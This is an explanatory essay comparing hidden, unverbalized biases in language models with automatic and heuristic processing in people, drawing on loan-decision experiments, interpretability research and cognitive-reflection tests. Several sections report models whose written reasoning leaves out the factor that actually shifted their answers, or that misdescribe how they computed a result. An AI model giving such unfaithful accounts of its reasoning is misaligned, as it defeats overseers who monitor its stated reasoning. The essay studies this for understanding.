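# Comparing hidden biases in language models with automatic and heuristic processing in people

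## What is being compared?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change their answer to a question when someone alters an irrelevant detail. The reasoning that the model writes out with its answer often doesn't mention that detail. Researchers who try to explain such hidden biases tend to turn to psychology, because people show something similar in practised skills that run without attention, such as typing, and in quick judgements made by rule of thumb.

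Suppose a bank uses a model to rate loan applications from 0 to 10. Two applications show the same income, debts and repayment record, and differ only in a line saying that the second applicant sings in a choir. The model gives the first a 6 and explains that the debts are heavy for the income. It gives the second a 7 and explains that the income covers the debts well. Neither explanation mentions the choir, and a loan officer who saw only one of the files would find nothing odd in it.

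Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) report a real pair much like this one in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer and changed a single sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, treating the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion as a reason. Nobody would find such a small shift by reading the explanations one at a time.

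### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers and sends those lists through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The lists partway through the stack are called the model's internal representations. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and starts another forward pass on the longer text, so each token of the answer takes one forward pass.

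The arithmetic in the layers depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. A pretrained model will continue text of any kind. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by adjusting the weights further, using examples of good answers and scores for the model's own answers. Nobody writes a rule about choirs at either stage, so if the model favours singers, the cause is some pattern in the text or the scores, which the developer may not know about.

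When the bank asks for a bare rating, the model has to get from the application to the number within a forward pass or two. On many problems it does better if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, because each later pass can build on everything written so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers use the number of tokens in that chain (reasoning tokens) as a rough measure of how much the model deliberated. They have to count the tokens the model writes, because the number can differ a lot from what the user asks for. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) allowed Claude Haiku 4.5 up to 8,192 reasoning tokens per question, and the model used 620 on average.

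A model generates its chain of thought with the same kind of forward pass as its answer, so the choir line may also have influenced a sentence like "the debts are heavy for the income." Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat the chain of thought as one more output to examine, not as a record of the model's internal processing.

### What makes it a bias

A bias here means a systematic shift in a model's answers caused by a factor that should not affect them. Both parts of this definition need clarification.

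Take "systematic" first. The invented pair of ratings would prove nothing on its own. A model that picks tokens with some randomness may give one and the same file a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday, so an experimenter has to repeat the question many times or use many files. Kraishan put each question to a model ten times in a plain version (the control) and ten times in a version that contained the suspect factor (the treatment), and then computed a score:

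$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

Here $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the mean answers in the control and the treatment, and $n$ is the number of options on the answer scale. $k$ is either +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people show. If the choir line lifted the mean rating from 6.0 to 6.5 on the bank's eleven-point scale, the size of the score would be 0.05. A score of zero means the factor made no difference to the average answer.

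For yes-or-no decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues make two versions of every application, one that plays the factor up and one that plays it down or removes it, and look only at the pairs in which the decision flips. If the factor has no effect, the flips are due to chance, and about as many should go one way as the other. They take a surplus in one direction as evidence of a bias if it is too large to attribute to chance.

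Counting cannot settle the other half, "should not matter". Kraishan avoids this problem by using questions whose two versions are designed to carry the same relevant information. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively and leave it to whoever runs their method to decide whether a factor was legitimate. For example, they found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description included no language preference. Some employers would call that unfair, while others would call it a sensible tie-breaker that went unmentioned.

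### Three senses of "below deliberation"

"Sub-deliberative bias" is a convenient but nonstandard term for a systematic influence on a model's answer that does not pass through its explicit reasoning. It covers three situations that are easy to confuse.

In sense A, the model answers without writing any reasoning. For example, it gives the choir singer a 7 and stops. Since there is no reasoning in which it could have mentioned the choir, we can't learn anything from the omission. An experimenter can produce this situation by using a model without a reasoning phase or by switching that phase off. Kraishan could switch it off for some models but not others (DeepSeek-R1 kept reasoning when he set its reasoning allowance to zero).

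In sense B, the model reasons in writing, and the factor is absent from the text. Arcuschin and colleagues call this an unverbalized bias, and they test for it by checking whether the chain of thought cites the factor as a reason in the pairs of applications where the decision flipped. Repeating "the applicant is Hindu" while summarising the file does not count as citing it, but writing that religion is "not a factor" does. The factor counts as unverbalized if the citation rate is 30% or lower, so a model with a bias in sense B can still cite the factor in a fair number of individual answers.

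In sense C, the model processes the factor outside the internal representations that it can report. Nothing in the text could establish this, so an experimenter has to examine the model's layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in its Claude models, called the J-space, that is a candidate for the representations a model can report.

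The three senses do not always occur together. A model that answers with only a 7 may represent the choir in a form it could report if asked, which is A without C. Or it may represent the choir in that form but write a page of reasoning that leaves it out, which is B without C and resembles a person keeping quiet more than a person who does not know. This difference hardly matters to someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning because, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, the omission defeats the monitoring whether or not it is deliberate. But it matters a great deal for the comparison with people, because sense C is the closest equivalent in a model to what psychologists call processing without awareness. Reading chains of thought can establish only sense B.

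Published papers seldom draw these distinctions. They mostly write of "implicit", "unverbalized" or "System 1-like" bias, and they don't use the last term consistently. Many writers liken a quick answer to System 1, psychology's name for fast and effortless thought, and a chain of thought to the slow and effortful System 2. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, instead calls all large language models "System 2 machines", because they produce text token by token and can reason in writing. He reserves "System 1" for specialised programs that go from input to decision in one or a few forward passes. By his definition, the bank's model is a System 2 machine even when it answers with just a number.

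### Practised skill and quick judgement in people

The human side of the comparison draws on two lines of research, one of which is on skill. In 1977 Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published two papers that distinguished controlled from automatic processing. Controlled processing takes a lot of attention, handles items mostly one at a time, and is easy to set up or change. Automatic processing takes almost no attention until a target appears, handles many items at once, and is hard to suppress once a person has learned it.

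The second of the pair, Shiffrin and Schneider's *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (1977), traced how controlled processing becomes automatic. Four people had to hold four consonants in mind and respond when one of them appeared in a series of twenty displays, each shown for a fifth of a second. The targets always came from one half of the alphabet and the other letters from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they caught rose from just over 50% to about 90%. All four reported working hard to rehearse the letters deliberately during the first 600 trials or so, after which they gradually stopped noticing any effort.

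After 2,100 trials, the experimenters swapped the two halves of the alphabet and told the participants. Knowing about the swap did not undo the habit, and performance fell well below its first-day level. Participants took about 2,100 more trials to get back to 90%, which they had first reached after about 900. Shiffrin and Schneider attribute the habit to consistency. A letter that is always a target comes to draw attention automatically, whereas letters that switch between being targets and distractors keep a person searching with effort.

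Later psychologists widened "automatic" well beyond letter search. The list in common use comes from John Bargh, who in 1994 gave four features. Wegner and Bargh apply them, in a 1998 chapter for the *Handbook of Social Psychology*, to the classic experiments of their field. A process is automatic in so far as the person:

- is not aware of it (awareness),
- did not mean to start it (intention),
- needs little effort or time for it (efficiency),
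- and finds it hard to stop or change (control).

The behaviour in those experiments usually had one or two of the four features, and Wegner and Bargh do not claim that it had all four at once. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, notes that some theorists care mainly about efficiency and others about lack of control. She reviews evidence that the features need not occur together, and advises anyone who calls a process automatic to specify which features they mean. The same advice applies to models, where "automatic" may mean only that the answer came quickly.

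A classic study of bystanders resembles the loan case. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané found that the number of other people present at an emergency affected how likely a person was to help. When asked afterwards, the participants all knew whether others had been present, but they did not feel that this had affected what they did. According to Moors, being conscious of a process requires being conscious of its input, its output, and the passage from one to the other. The bystanders were conscious of the first two but not the third. Much the same seems to be true of everyday choices between people. W. W. Norton's *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing*, an extract from a social psychology textbook, notes that we often cannot correctly explain why we chose one job applicant over another. A model shows the same pattern in its written output when it copies the choir line into its summary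 of the file and then explains the rating by the debts.

The other source of the comparison is research on judgement. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives a quick answer from little information. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described three heuristics, of which adjustment from an anchor comes up most often in work on language models. In the paper's demonstration, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. This effect of an irrelevant number on a later estimate is called anchoring. Offering participants payment for accuracy did not reduce it.

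*Judgment under Uncertainty* presents heuristics as economical and usually effective rather than as defects, though the errors they produce are systematic and therefore predictable. A heuristic differs from a practised habit. People's estimates drift towards a number spun on a wheel without any training, whereas people learn to spot a particular consonant automatically through repeated practice, not by using a rule of thumb. Comparing a model's biases with heuristics therefore relies on different evidence from comparing them with practised habits, even where a paper mentions both in one sentence.

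Dual-process theory groups automatic and heuristic processing together. It holds that human judgement combines fast, automatic processing with slow, deliberate processing. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a version in which fast processing supplies a default answer and slow processing may then replace it. They prefer the names Type 1 and Type 2 to System 1 and System 2 because "system" suggests two distinct mechanisms in the head, and they think of Type 1 as a collection of many processes, including habits and practised skills. They distinguish Type 2 by its heavy use of working memory (the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about) and its capacity for hypothetical thinking. Type 2 processing is usually slow, but they don't define it by its slowness.

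In their account, deliberation may override a fast answer, but it may also let the answer stand. Evans lists among the fallacies about the theory the idea that fast processing is always responsible for bias and slow processing is always correct. A simpler version still circulates outside the specialist literature. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) notes that Daniel Kahneman himself described his two systems as "fictitious characters", but that the lesson that spread was that intuition makes the errors and deliberation corrects them. Psychologists also dispute whether there are two kinds of process at all. Only the simpler version gives a clear prediction about reasoning models.

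### Four claims that experiments can test

The analogy between hidden biases in language models and automatic processing in people helps us learn about models only if it implies claims that could turn out false. It implies four such claims, and each needs its own test in models because the features of automaticity can occur separately in people.

1. Models learn hidden biases by repetition. In the letter experiments a consistent pairing, repeated over many hundreds of trials, built a response that was slow to undo. The counterpart in a model would be a pairing that recurs throughout the training text, such as a kind of name with a kind of job. More frequent pairings should then leave stronger biases, and an instruction to ignore them should do little. A bias that appears after a handful of examples, or vanishes at a word from the user, would fit badly.

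2. Models cannot report them. This asks for more than silence. A chain of thought that leaves out the choir shows that the model did not report it, and whether it could have is a separate matter, one that calls for direct questions to the model or a look at its internal representations.

3. Hidden biases show in indirect tests. Psychologists speak of implicit bias when a person disavows a prejudice and yet shows it in a test that never asks about it outright, for instance one that times how quickly they sort faces and words into pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work by Bai and colleagues that adapted such a test, the Implicit Association Test, to language models. Paired loan applications are an indirect test as well, since nobody asks the model what it thinks of choirs. The claim needs a contrast, though: the bias should appear when the test is indirect and fade when someone puts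 the question plainly. A model that shows the same preference both ways has a bias, and there is nothing implicit about it.

4. Hidden biases weaken under deliberation. Kraishan turns this into a prediction with numbers in it. If a chain of thought does for a model what deliberation is supposed to do for a person, then the size of $s$ should fall as the count of reasoning tokens rises, much as a symptom eases with the dose of a drug.

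The second and fourth claims are in tension. If nothing in the model's reportable processing registers that the choir changed the rating, it is unclear what further reasoning would have to work on. Tversky and Kahneman's participants could earn money for accuracy, but their estimates still moved towards the number on the wheel, perhaps because they had no idea that there was anything to correct. Deliberation might still help indirectly. If a model works through the income, the debts and the repayment record one by one and bases its rating on them, the choir has less opportunity to affect the result, even if the model never detects that effect. Or the choir may affect each of those steps, so that the model arrives at the same 7 with a longer explanation.

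## How is the comparison with practised movement drawn?

Writers who compare a model's hidden biases with practised movement have in mind a skill that a person performs well but describes badly or not at all. Someone learning to type, for example, hunts for each key. A year later they can find the keys while thinking about the sentence, but they may struggle to say where the B is without moving a finger.

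### How a movement becomes automatic

In 1967, Paul Fitts and Michael Posner gave the textbook account of how people learn movements. *C-SMB 2.0*, which presents a theory of learning key-press sequences, sums up their three stages. In the cognitive stage, the learner attends consciously to each movement and is slow and inaccurate. In the associative stage, the movements become more accurate and need less conscious control. In the autonomous stage, they are fast and accurate and take almost no conscious effort.

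A skill in the autonomous stage should not get worse when the person does something else at the same time. In *From stiffness to automaticity*, older adults who trained in juggling for four weeks learned an effective new way of controlling their posture, but it still took up their attention, so they had not reached this stage.

The three stages describe the change without explaining it, and *C-SMB 2.0* calls the scheme a loose interpretation of everyday observations and of data on aimed movements. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed a mechanism. A beginner works out the answer by some general method, and each attempt leaves its own trace in memory, whether or not the person means to learn anything. When the same problem recurs, the person retrieves old answers while also working through the general method, and responds with whichever answer arrives first.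 As traces accumulate, retrieval finishes first more often, until the person stops using the general method. In Logan's example of arithmetic, children first add single digits by counting, then learn the sums by heart, and later break bigger problems into pieces that they can solve from memory.

The theory predicts a particular learning curve, known as the power law of practice:

$$RT = a + bN^{-c}$$

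$RT$ is the time a response takes and $N$ is the number of practice trials. $a$ is the fastest time the person can reach, $b$ is how much slower than that they are on the first trial, and $c$ is the rate of learning. For a typist with the invented values $a$ = 300 milliseconds, $b$ = 900 milliseconds and $c$ = 0.5, the first attempt at a key takes 1,200 milliseconds, the fourth 750, the hundredth 390 and the ten-thousandth 309. The time falls by 450 milliseconds over the first four attempts and by 441 over the next 9,996.

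Psychologists disagree about the exact shape of the curve. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) attributes the power law's early success to averaging. In a group, everyone gets faster at first, but later only the slow learners still have room to improve, which stretches out the tail of the average curve. When researchers fitted each person's data separately, an exponential curve usually fitted better, and Evans and colleagues improved the fit further in most tasks by allowing for a slow start. Timothy Rickard gave people made-up arithmetic problems and found that they had switched completely from calculating the answers to remembering them by about the 60th exposure to each problem. The power law held within each strategy but not across the switch, which he counts as evidence against Logan's theory.

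The researchers all agree that people respond faster with practice, and Logan and Rickard both find that the gain is largely confined to the problems a person has practised. So the comparison with models doesn't depend on which of them is right about the curve.

### Skills that people cannot describe

*Choking under pressure* describes explicit monitoring, a theory of why experts fail when it matters most. Beginners follow rules that they can put into words. With practice, the rules turn into knowledge that experts can use quickly but can no longer explain well. Pressure makes experts anxious to get the movement right, so they go back to controlling it step by step, which disrupts it and may leave them performing like beginners.

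Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested this idea on golfers. In experiments published in 2001, experienced players had more to say than novices about how to putt in general, but remembered less about the putt they had just made. In a 2002 follow-up with two colleagues, experienced players putted worse when they had to focus on their swing than when they had to listen for a tone.

*Motor learning in golf*, a review, similarly reports that players do better when they direct their attention away from their own body. The usual explanation is that conscious thought then interferes less with automatic movement. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because the benefit appears in the first block of practice, when learners have little automatic movement to interfere with.

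The golf experiments are the safer evidence that people can perform a skill without being able to report how. A more striking experiment, which suggests that the hand may use different information from the verbal report, is disputed. A disc looks bigger when small circles surround it than when large circles do. Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues found in 1995 that people's judgements followed this illusion, but their fingers opened to something close to the disc's real size as they reached for it. Volker Franz and colleagues objected in 2000 that the judging and grasping tasks were not comparable. When they matched the tasks, the illusion affected both about equally.

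### From the typist to the model

In this comparison, training corresponds to practice, and the weights correspond to procedural memory, which is memory for how to do something. A forward pass corresponds to the movement itself, and a chain of thought to verbal instruction, such as the rules a beginner repeats under their breath. On this reading, the bank's model gives the choir singer a 7 much as a typist's finger goes to the B.

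Anthropic uses the comparison for its own models: it describes continuing a Spanish passage as a practised skill that runs automatically, outside the J-space.

Some of these pairs fit better than others. The weights hold facts, such as Austin being the capital of Texas, as well as skills, so they correspond to more than procedural memory. The chain of thought fits least well as the counterpart of a coach's instructions. Those instructions are a different kind of thing from a golf swing, but a model produces both its reasoning and its answers through forward passes, so if a forward pass is a practised movement, each word of the reasoning is one too.

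### Adding one way and explaining another

The best-known example of a model misdescribing its own skill comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. To make the model's layers readable, they built a stand-in for part of the network from 30 million components called features. Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how the features influenced one another in producing an answer.

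For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel routes in the model. One estimates the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeding into a feature for sums near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two, since a sum near 92 that ends in 5 must be 95.

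When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the 95 in that conversation too, and found the same features behind it as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, mostly written by people. It learned to do arithmetic because training adjusted its weights towards the right answer, and nothing in that process required its method to match its explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, points out that the text gave the model no hints about how to add "in its head".

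The last-digit route looks a lot like Logan's account of children. The model has memorised the sums of single digits, and it breaks bigger problems into parts where it can use them. But it also uses these sums in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted the minute at which an astronomical measurement would end, and again when it predicted the year of a journal volume from the volume number. In the journal example, the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Logan expects automatic skill to transfer poorly to new situations, but this skill transfers widely, unless the training text already contained enough tables and citations that none of these situations were new.

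The model also acquired its skill differently from a golfer. In the explicit monitoring account, the expert's unspoken knowledge began as rules that they could once state. Similarly, an adult who claims to have carried the 1 may be remembering a method they used at school. On Lindsey and colleagues' account, the model's explanation of how it adds was never the source of its skill. The explanation is closer to the general advice on putting that Beilock and Carr's experts gave fluently.

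This example is limited evidence, because it involves one small model and the mismatch rests on one short exchange. The model may have taken "how did you get that?" as a request for the usual method. The tracing technique gave its inventors a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That picture is of the simplified stand-in, although experiments like the one with the journal year show that parts of it hold for the model itself. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the addition result to Aglioti's illusion, as a similar gap between acting and reporting, but they add that the evidence for such a gap in models is still thin.

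### When written reasoning makes answers worse

Attending to the steps of a skill can make a person perform it worse, so if the comparison holds, a model should sometimes do worse when it writes out its steps. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They took six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words, scaled them up, and gave them to models with and without an instruction to reason first.

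One task used an artificial grammar, a hidden set of rules that generates strings of letters. After seeing some examples, people can tell which new strings fit without being able to say why, and in some studies they do worse if they have to look for the rules. Liu and colleagues gave each model 15 strings and asked whether another string fit the same grammar, using 4,400 problems from 100 grammars. In another task, the model had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes through the list. A simple rule gave the right label for eight of them, while the licence plates identified all ten. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was tested on all six tasks.

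| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Recognising a face among similar ones | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | 2.9 passes needed | 12.5 passes needed |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency (largest question set) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 38% correct | 40% correct |
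| Choosing the best of four flats (clearest differences) | 80% correct | 87% correct |

The first three rows match the human pattern, and most other models changed in the same direction. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, reasoning made no significant difference on the grammar task. The paper's headline figure is a fall of 36.3 percentage points on that task, but it compares GPT-4o with a different model, o1-preview, whose reasoning Liu and colleagues could not switch off. The drop within GPT-4o is better evidence because it compares the same model with and without reasoning.

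In the vehicle task, GPT-4o with reasoning stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the simple rule. It recovered when the prompt explicitly told it to match licence plates. So the written steps led it to a worse strategy, which it could drop when told, rather than interfering with its ability to do the task.

The cup task matters most for a comparison with movement, because it is the only one of the six in which people benefit from imagining a movement. They have to judge how much water to put in one cup so that it reaches the rim at the same tilt as the water in another, and they do this better by imagining the tilt than by reasoning in words. None of the five models tested did significantly better or worse when reasoning in words than when answering directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because models have no experience of moving. However, with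 only 100 problems and most scores for direct answers around 40%, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Where models did get worse, Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to limits that models share with people who think in words. Language captures the details of a face poorly, and explaining things in words favours simple rules over exceptions. Neither explanation involves automatic skill, and Liu and colleagues say they don't claim that models and people work in the same way.

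Their models are now old, but reasoning can still lower the scores of newer ones. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations with individual characters. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score when the prompt contained one worked example, and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on tasks it already did nearly perfectly. Qwen got worse at recognising palindromes, among other tasks, which a person would normally do by deliberately checking each letter. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended reasoning helped with questions about social intent but sometimes led a model away from a correct first answer on questions about simple physics. If reasoning can also harm performance on tasks that people do deliberately, a lower score isn't enough to show that the model had a human-like automatic skill.

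*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the grammar result may be linked to hidden bias, because models may learn associations between words, including prejudiced ones, in the same statistical way they learn a letter grammar. If so, written reasoning might alter both, though the paper's experiments showed important limits to this idea.

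### Training the steps away

In Fitts and Posner's scheme, a skill starts out as deliberate steps and ends up without them. Developers can put a model through a similar change, as Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber did in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). They trained a model to write out its reasoning, then removed the written steps a few at a time, training it further at each stage, until it gave only the answer. With this method, GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, whereas training on answers alone failed beyond four digits.

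*Thinker* (2025) found a weaker effect of the same kind. It trains a model to give a quick answer, check it, rework it at length if it is wrong, and then summarise the reasoning. A small model's quick answers to mathematics problems averaged 26.75% accuracy when training included the summary step and 24.84% when it did not. The researchers suggest that summarising distils the long reasoning into something the model can use immediately, but a gap of under two percentage points in one comparison is weak evidence for this.

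Deng and colleagues' experiment is the closest parallel in a model to a person's path from beginner to expert, and it shows that a model can learn to do without steps it once needed to write. It also suggests one way a hidden bias could arise. If the bank's model used to write "sings in a choir, so probably reliable" and the developer then trained the written steps away, choir membership might still raise the rating without appearing in the text. Neither experiment looked for this, since both used only mathematics.

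### No speed-up to measure

The power law of practice has no direct counterpart in a deployed model. A typist gets faster by typing, but the bank's model rates its ten-thousandth application with the same weights as its first because, as Dehaene and Naccache note, a conversation leaves a model's long-term connections unchanged. GPT-4o did improve from one pass to the next on the vehicles, but only because its prompt still contained the earlier guesses and corrections. The improvement would disappear if they were deleted.

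Even during training, response time would not fall, because a standard forward pass goes through the same number of layers for a phrase that appeared a million times in the training text as for one that appeared twice. One could plot the model's accuracy, or the size of a bias, against the number of appearances. That would be a useful test of the claim that models learn hidden biases by repetition, but it would measure how much the model had learned, not how fast it responded. None of the experiments above varied how often something appeared in training. Counting reasoning tokens doesn't help either, since the count doesn't depend on the speed of a single pass.

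The fixed number of layers also means that, if efficiency is the test of automaticity, everything a model does within a single forward pass is equally automatic. Yet Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can make a short chain of inferences within one pass, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In Logan's theory, by contrast, automatic performance means retrieving a stored answer in one step. The forward pass therefore can't distinguish automatic from deliberate processing in a model the way speed and effort do in a person.

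A narrower version of the comparison still holds, in which a model can misdescribe a procedure it has learned because it learned the procedure and the description separately. That is enough to explain why the bank's model doesn't mention the choir. Training may have given the model a way of rating applicants that favours singers. It also gave the model a way of explaining ratings, learned from text in which people justify credit decisions by income and debts and hardly ever mention choirs. If so, the explanation should still sound like an ordinary loan officer's even if an experimenter changes the internal process that produced the rating of 7.

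## Do models make the errors that people make when they judge quickly?

A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 1.10 dollars and the pair 1.20. If the ball costs $x$ cents, the bat costs $x + 100$, so

$$x + (x + 100) = 110, \qquad 2x = 10, \qquad x = 5$$

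and the ball costs 5 cents. The problem belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short questions that Shane Frederick published in 2005. It has become a standard way to look for human-like heuristics in language models, which is the other half of the comparison with people.

Psychologists read the 10-cent answer as a sign of fast processing because it is so predictable. Someone who set up the equation and made a slip could get almost any number, but the wrong answers cluster at 10 cents, which anyone can get by subtracting one amount in the question from the other. In dual-process terms, the subtraction supplies a default answer, and people accept it without using deliberation to check the total. This inference is uncertain even for people, since a person can think hard and still get the problem wrong, and a practised person can see at once that the answer is 5 cents.

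An error can't show that a model answered quickly, because the model uses the same number of layers to produce a 5 as a 10. But the error can still hint at which calculation the answer follows. If two objects cost $T$ together and differ in price by $D$, the tempting answer for the cheaper object's price is $T - D$, which is twice the right answer, $(T - D)/2$. An experimenter can therefore invent new objects and prices and know in advance which wrong answer would match the error people make.

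### GPT-3 and the published questions

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the largest models of its day, twelve short problems from the psychology literature. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three of Frederick's questions. It also failed the Linda problem, which describes a woman as outspoken, bright and politically active. It judged Linda more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 answered six of the twelve problems correctly, and its six errors were ones that people commonly make.

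Binz and Schulz distrusted this match because the problems are famous and GPT-3's training text probably included them or close copies, so they altered some of the problems. When they wrote that the bat costs a dollar more than *the bat*, which makes no sense, GPT-3 still answered that the ball costs 10 cents. A hurried person might miss that change too, but other failures looked less human. In one puzzle, the task is to choose which of four cards, marked A, K, 4 and 7, to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the back. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, while most people choose A and 4. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order, it chose A and K. Given that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green, it put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%.

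A model can make a human-like error for several reasons. It may have memorized the published question and an answer to it. It may have learned the error from training text in which many people make it or textbooks describe people making it. Or it may have learned a shortcut, such as subtracting one price from the other, that works on most questions of that kind but fails on this one. Of these, the shortcut is the closest equivalent to a human heuristic.

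These explanations predict different results when the question changes. An answer stored with the published wording should not help with new objects and prices. A shortcut should still produce $T - D$ whatever the objects are. The prediction from imitation is less definite, because a model that has learned a kind of mistake from people may also make it about new objects.

### New questions, and an error that went away

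In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski replaced Frederick's questions with 150 new ones, 50 based on each. One example, from the preprint *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), asks for the price of a camera when a potato and the camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs a dollar more than the camera. The correct answer is 20 cents, and the tempting one is 40. The researchers also used 50 questions with a false premise, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", they asked it separately where the church is, and counted the first answer as a lapse only if the model correctly said Barcelona.

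They gave the questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 455 people. The table compares the people with three of the later models.

| | Arithmetic questions: right answer | Arithmetic questions: tempting answer | False-premise questions: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

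The smallest models gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, because they could not follow the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered one of them with "a lot". The largest versions of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 70% to 90% of the time. A model has to be fairly capable before it can make this mistake. The large GPT-3 models also made it on questions about potatoes and cameras, so they can't have been repeating a memorized "10 cents" from the bat-and-ball problem.

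The error then largely disappeared in ChatGPT. Written reasoning explains some of the change, since almost all of ChatGPT-3.5's answers included working. But when Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, it was still right 88% of the time, down from 95%, and gave the tempting answer only 10% of the time. Making davinci-003 use algebra cut its tempting answers from 80% to 29%, but it was right only 28% of the time because it now made other errors that people seldom make.

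Solved examples worked better, and with 30 of them in the prompt, davinci-003's accuracy on bat-and-ball questions rose from 0% to 78%. It wrote no algebra, so it had presumably learned to subtract the difference from the total and halve the remainder, which is a better shortcut rather than a slower kind of thinking. On another of Frederick's patterns (if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100?), two examples raised accuracy from 2% to 92%. By contrast, participants in Shiffrin and Schneider's letter experiments needed thousands of trials to unlearn the habits they had practised. The tempting answer in GPT-3 behaves like a default that examples in the prompt can replace, so it resembles a heuristic more than a practised habit.

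Memorization may still explain why ChatGPT did so well. Hagendorff and colleagues concede that many of their arithmetic questions follow a rigid pattern, and that the training data might have contained enough similar questions for a model to solve them from memory. They think this is less likely for the false-premise questions, which vary much more. The new wording of the questions is therefore stronger evidence about GPT-3's errors than about later models' successes.

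*Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) summarises another study that checked whether models rely on memorised answers. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 common decision biases, using both the published tests and new versions set in business operations. The models answered consistently across the two sets. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 but more biased in several contexts, so human-like errors had not disappeared in general, even though the 10-cent answer had.

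### When a believable conclusion passes for a valid one

People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, an effect psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people accept that if all students read, and some people who read write essays, then some students write essays. This doesn't follow, because the essay writers might all be people who aren't students. Far fewer people accept the same argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors".

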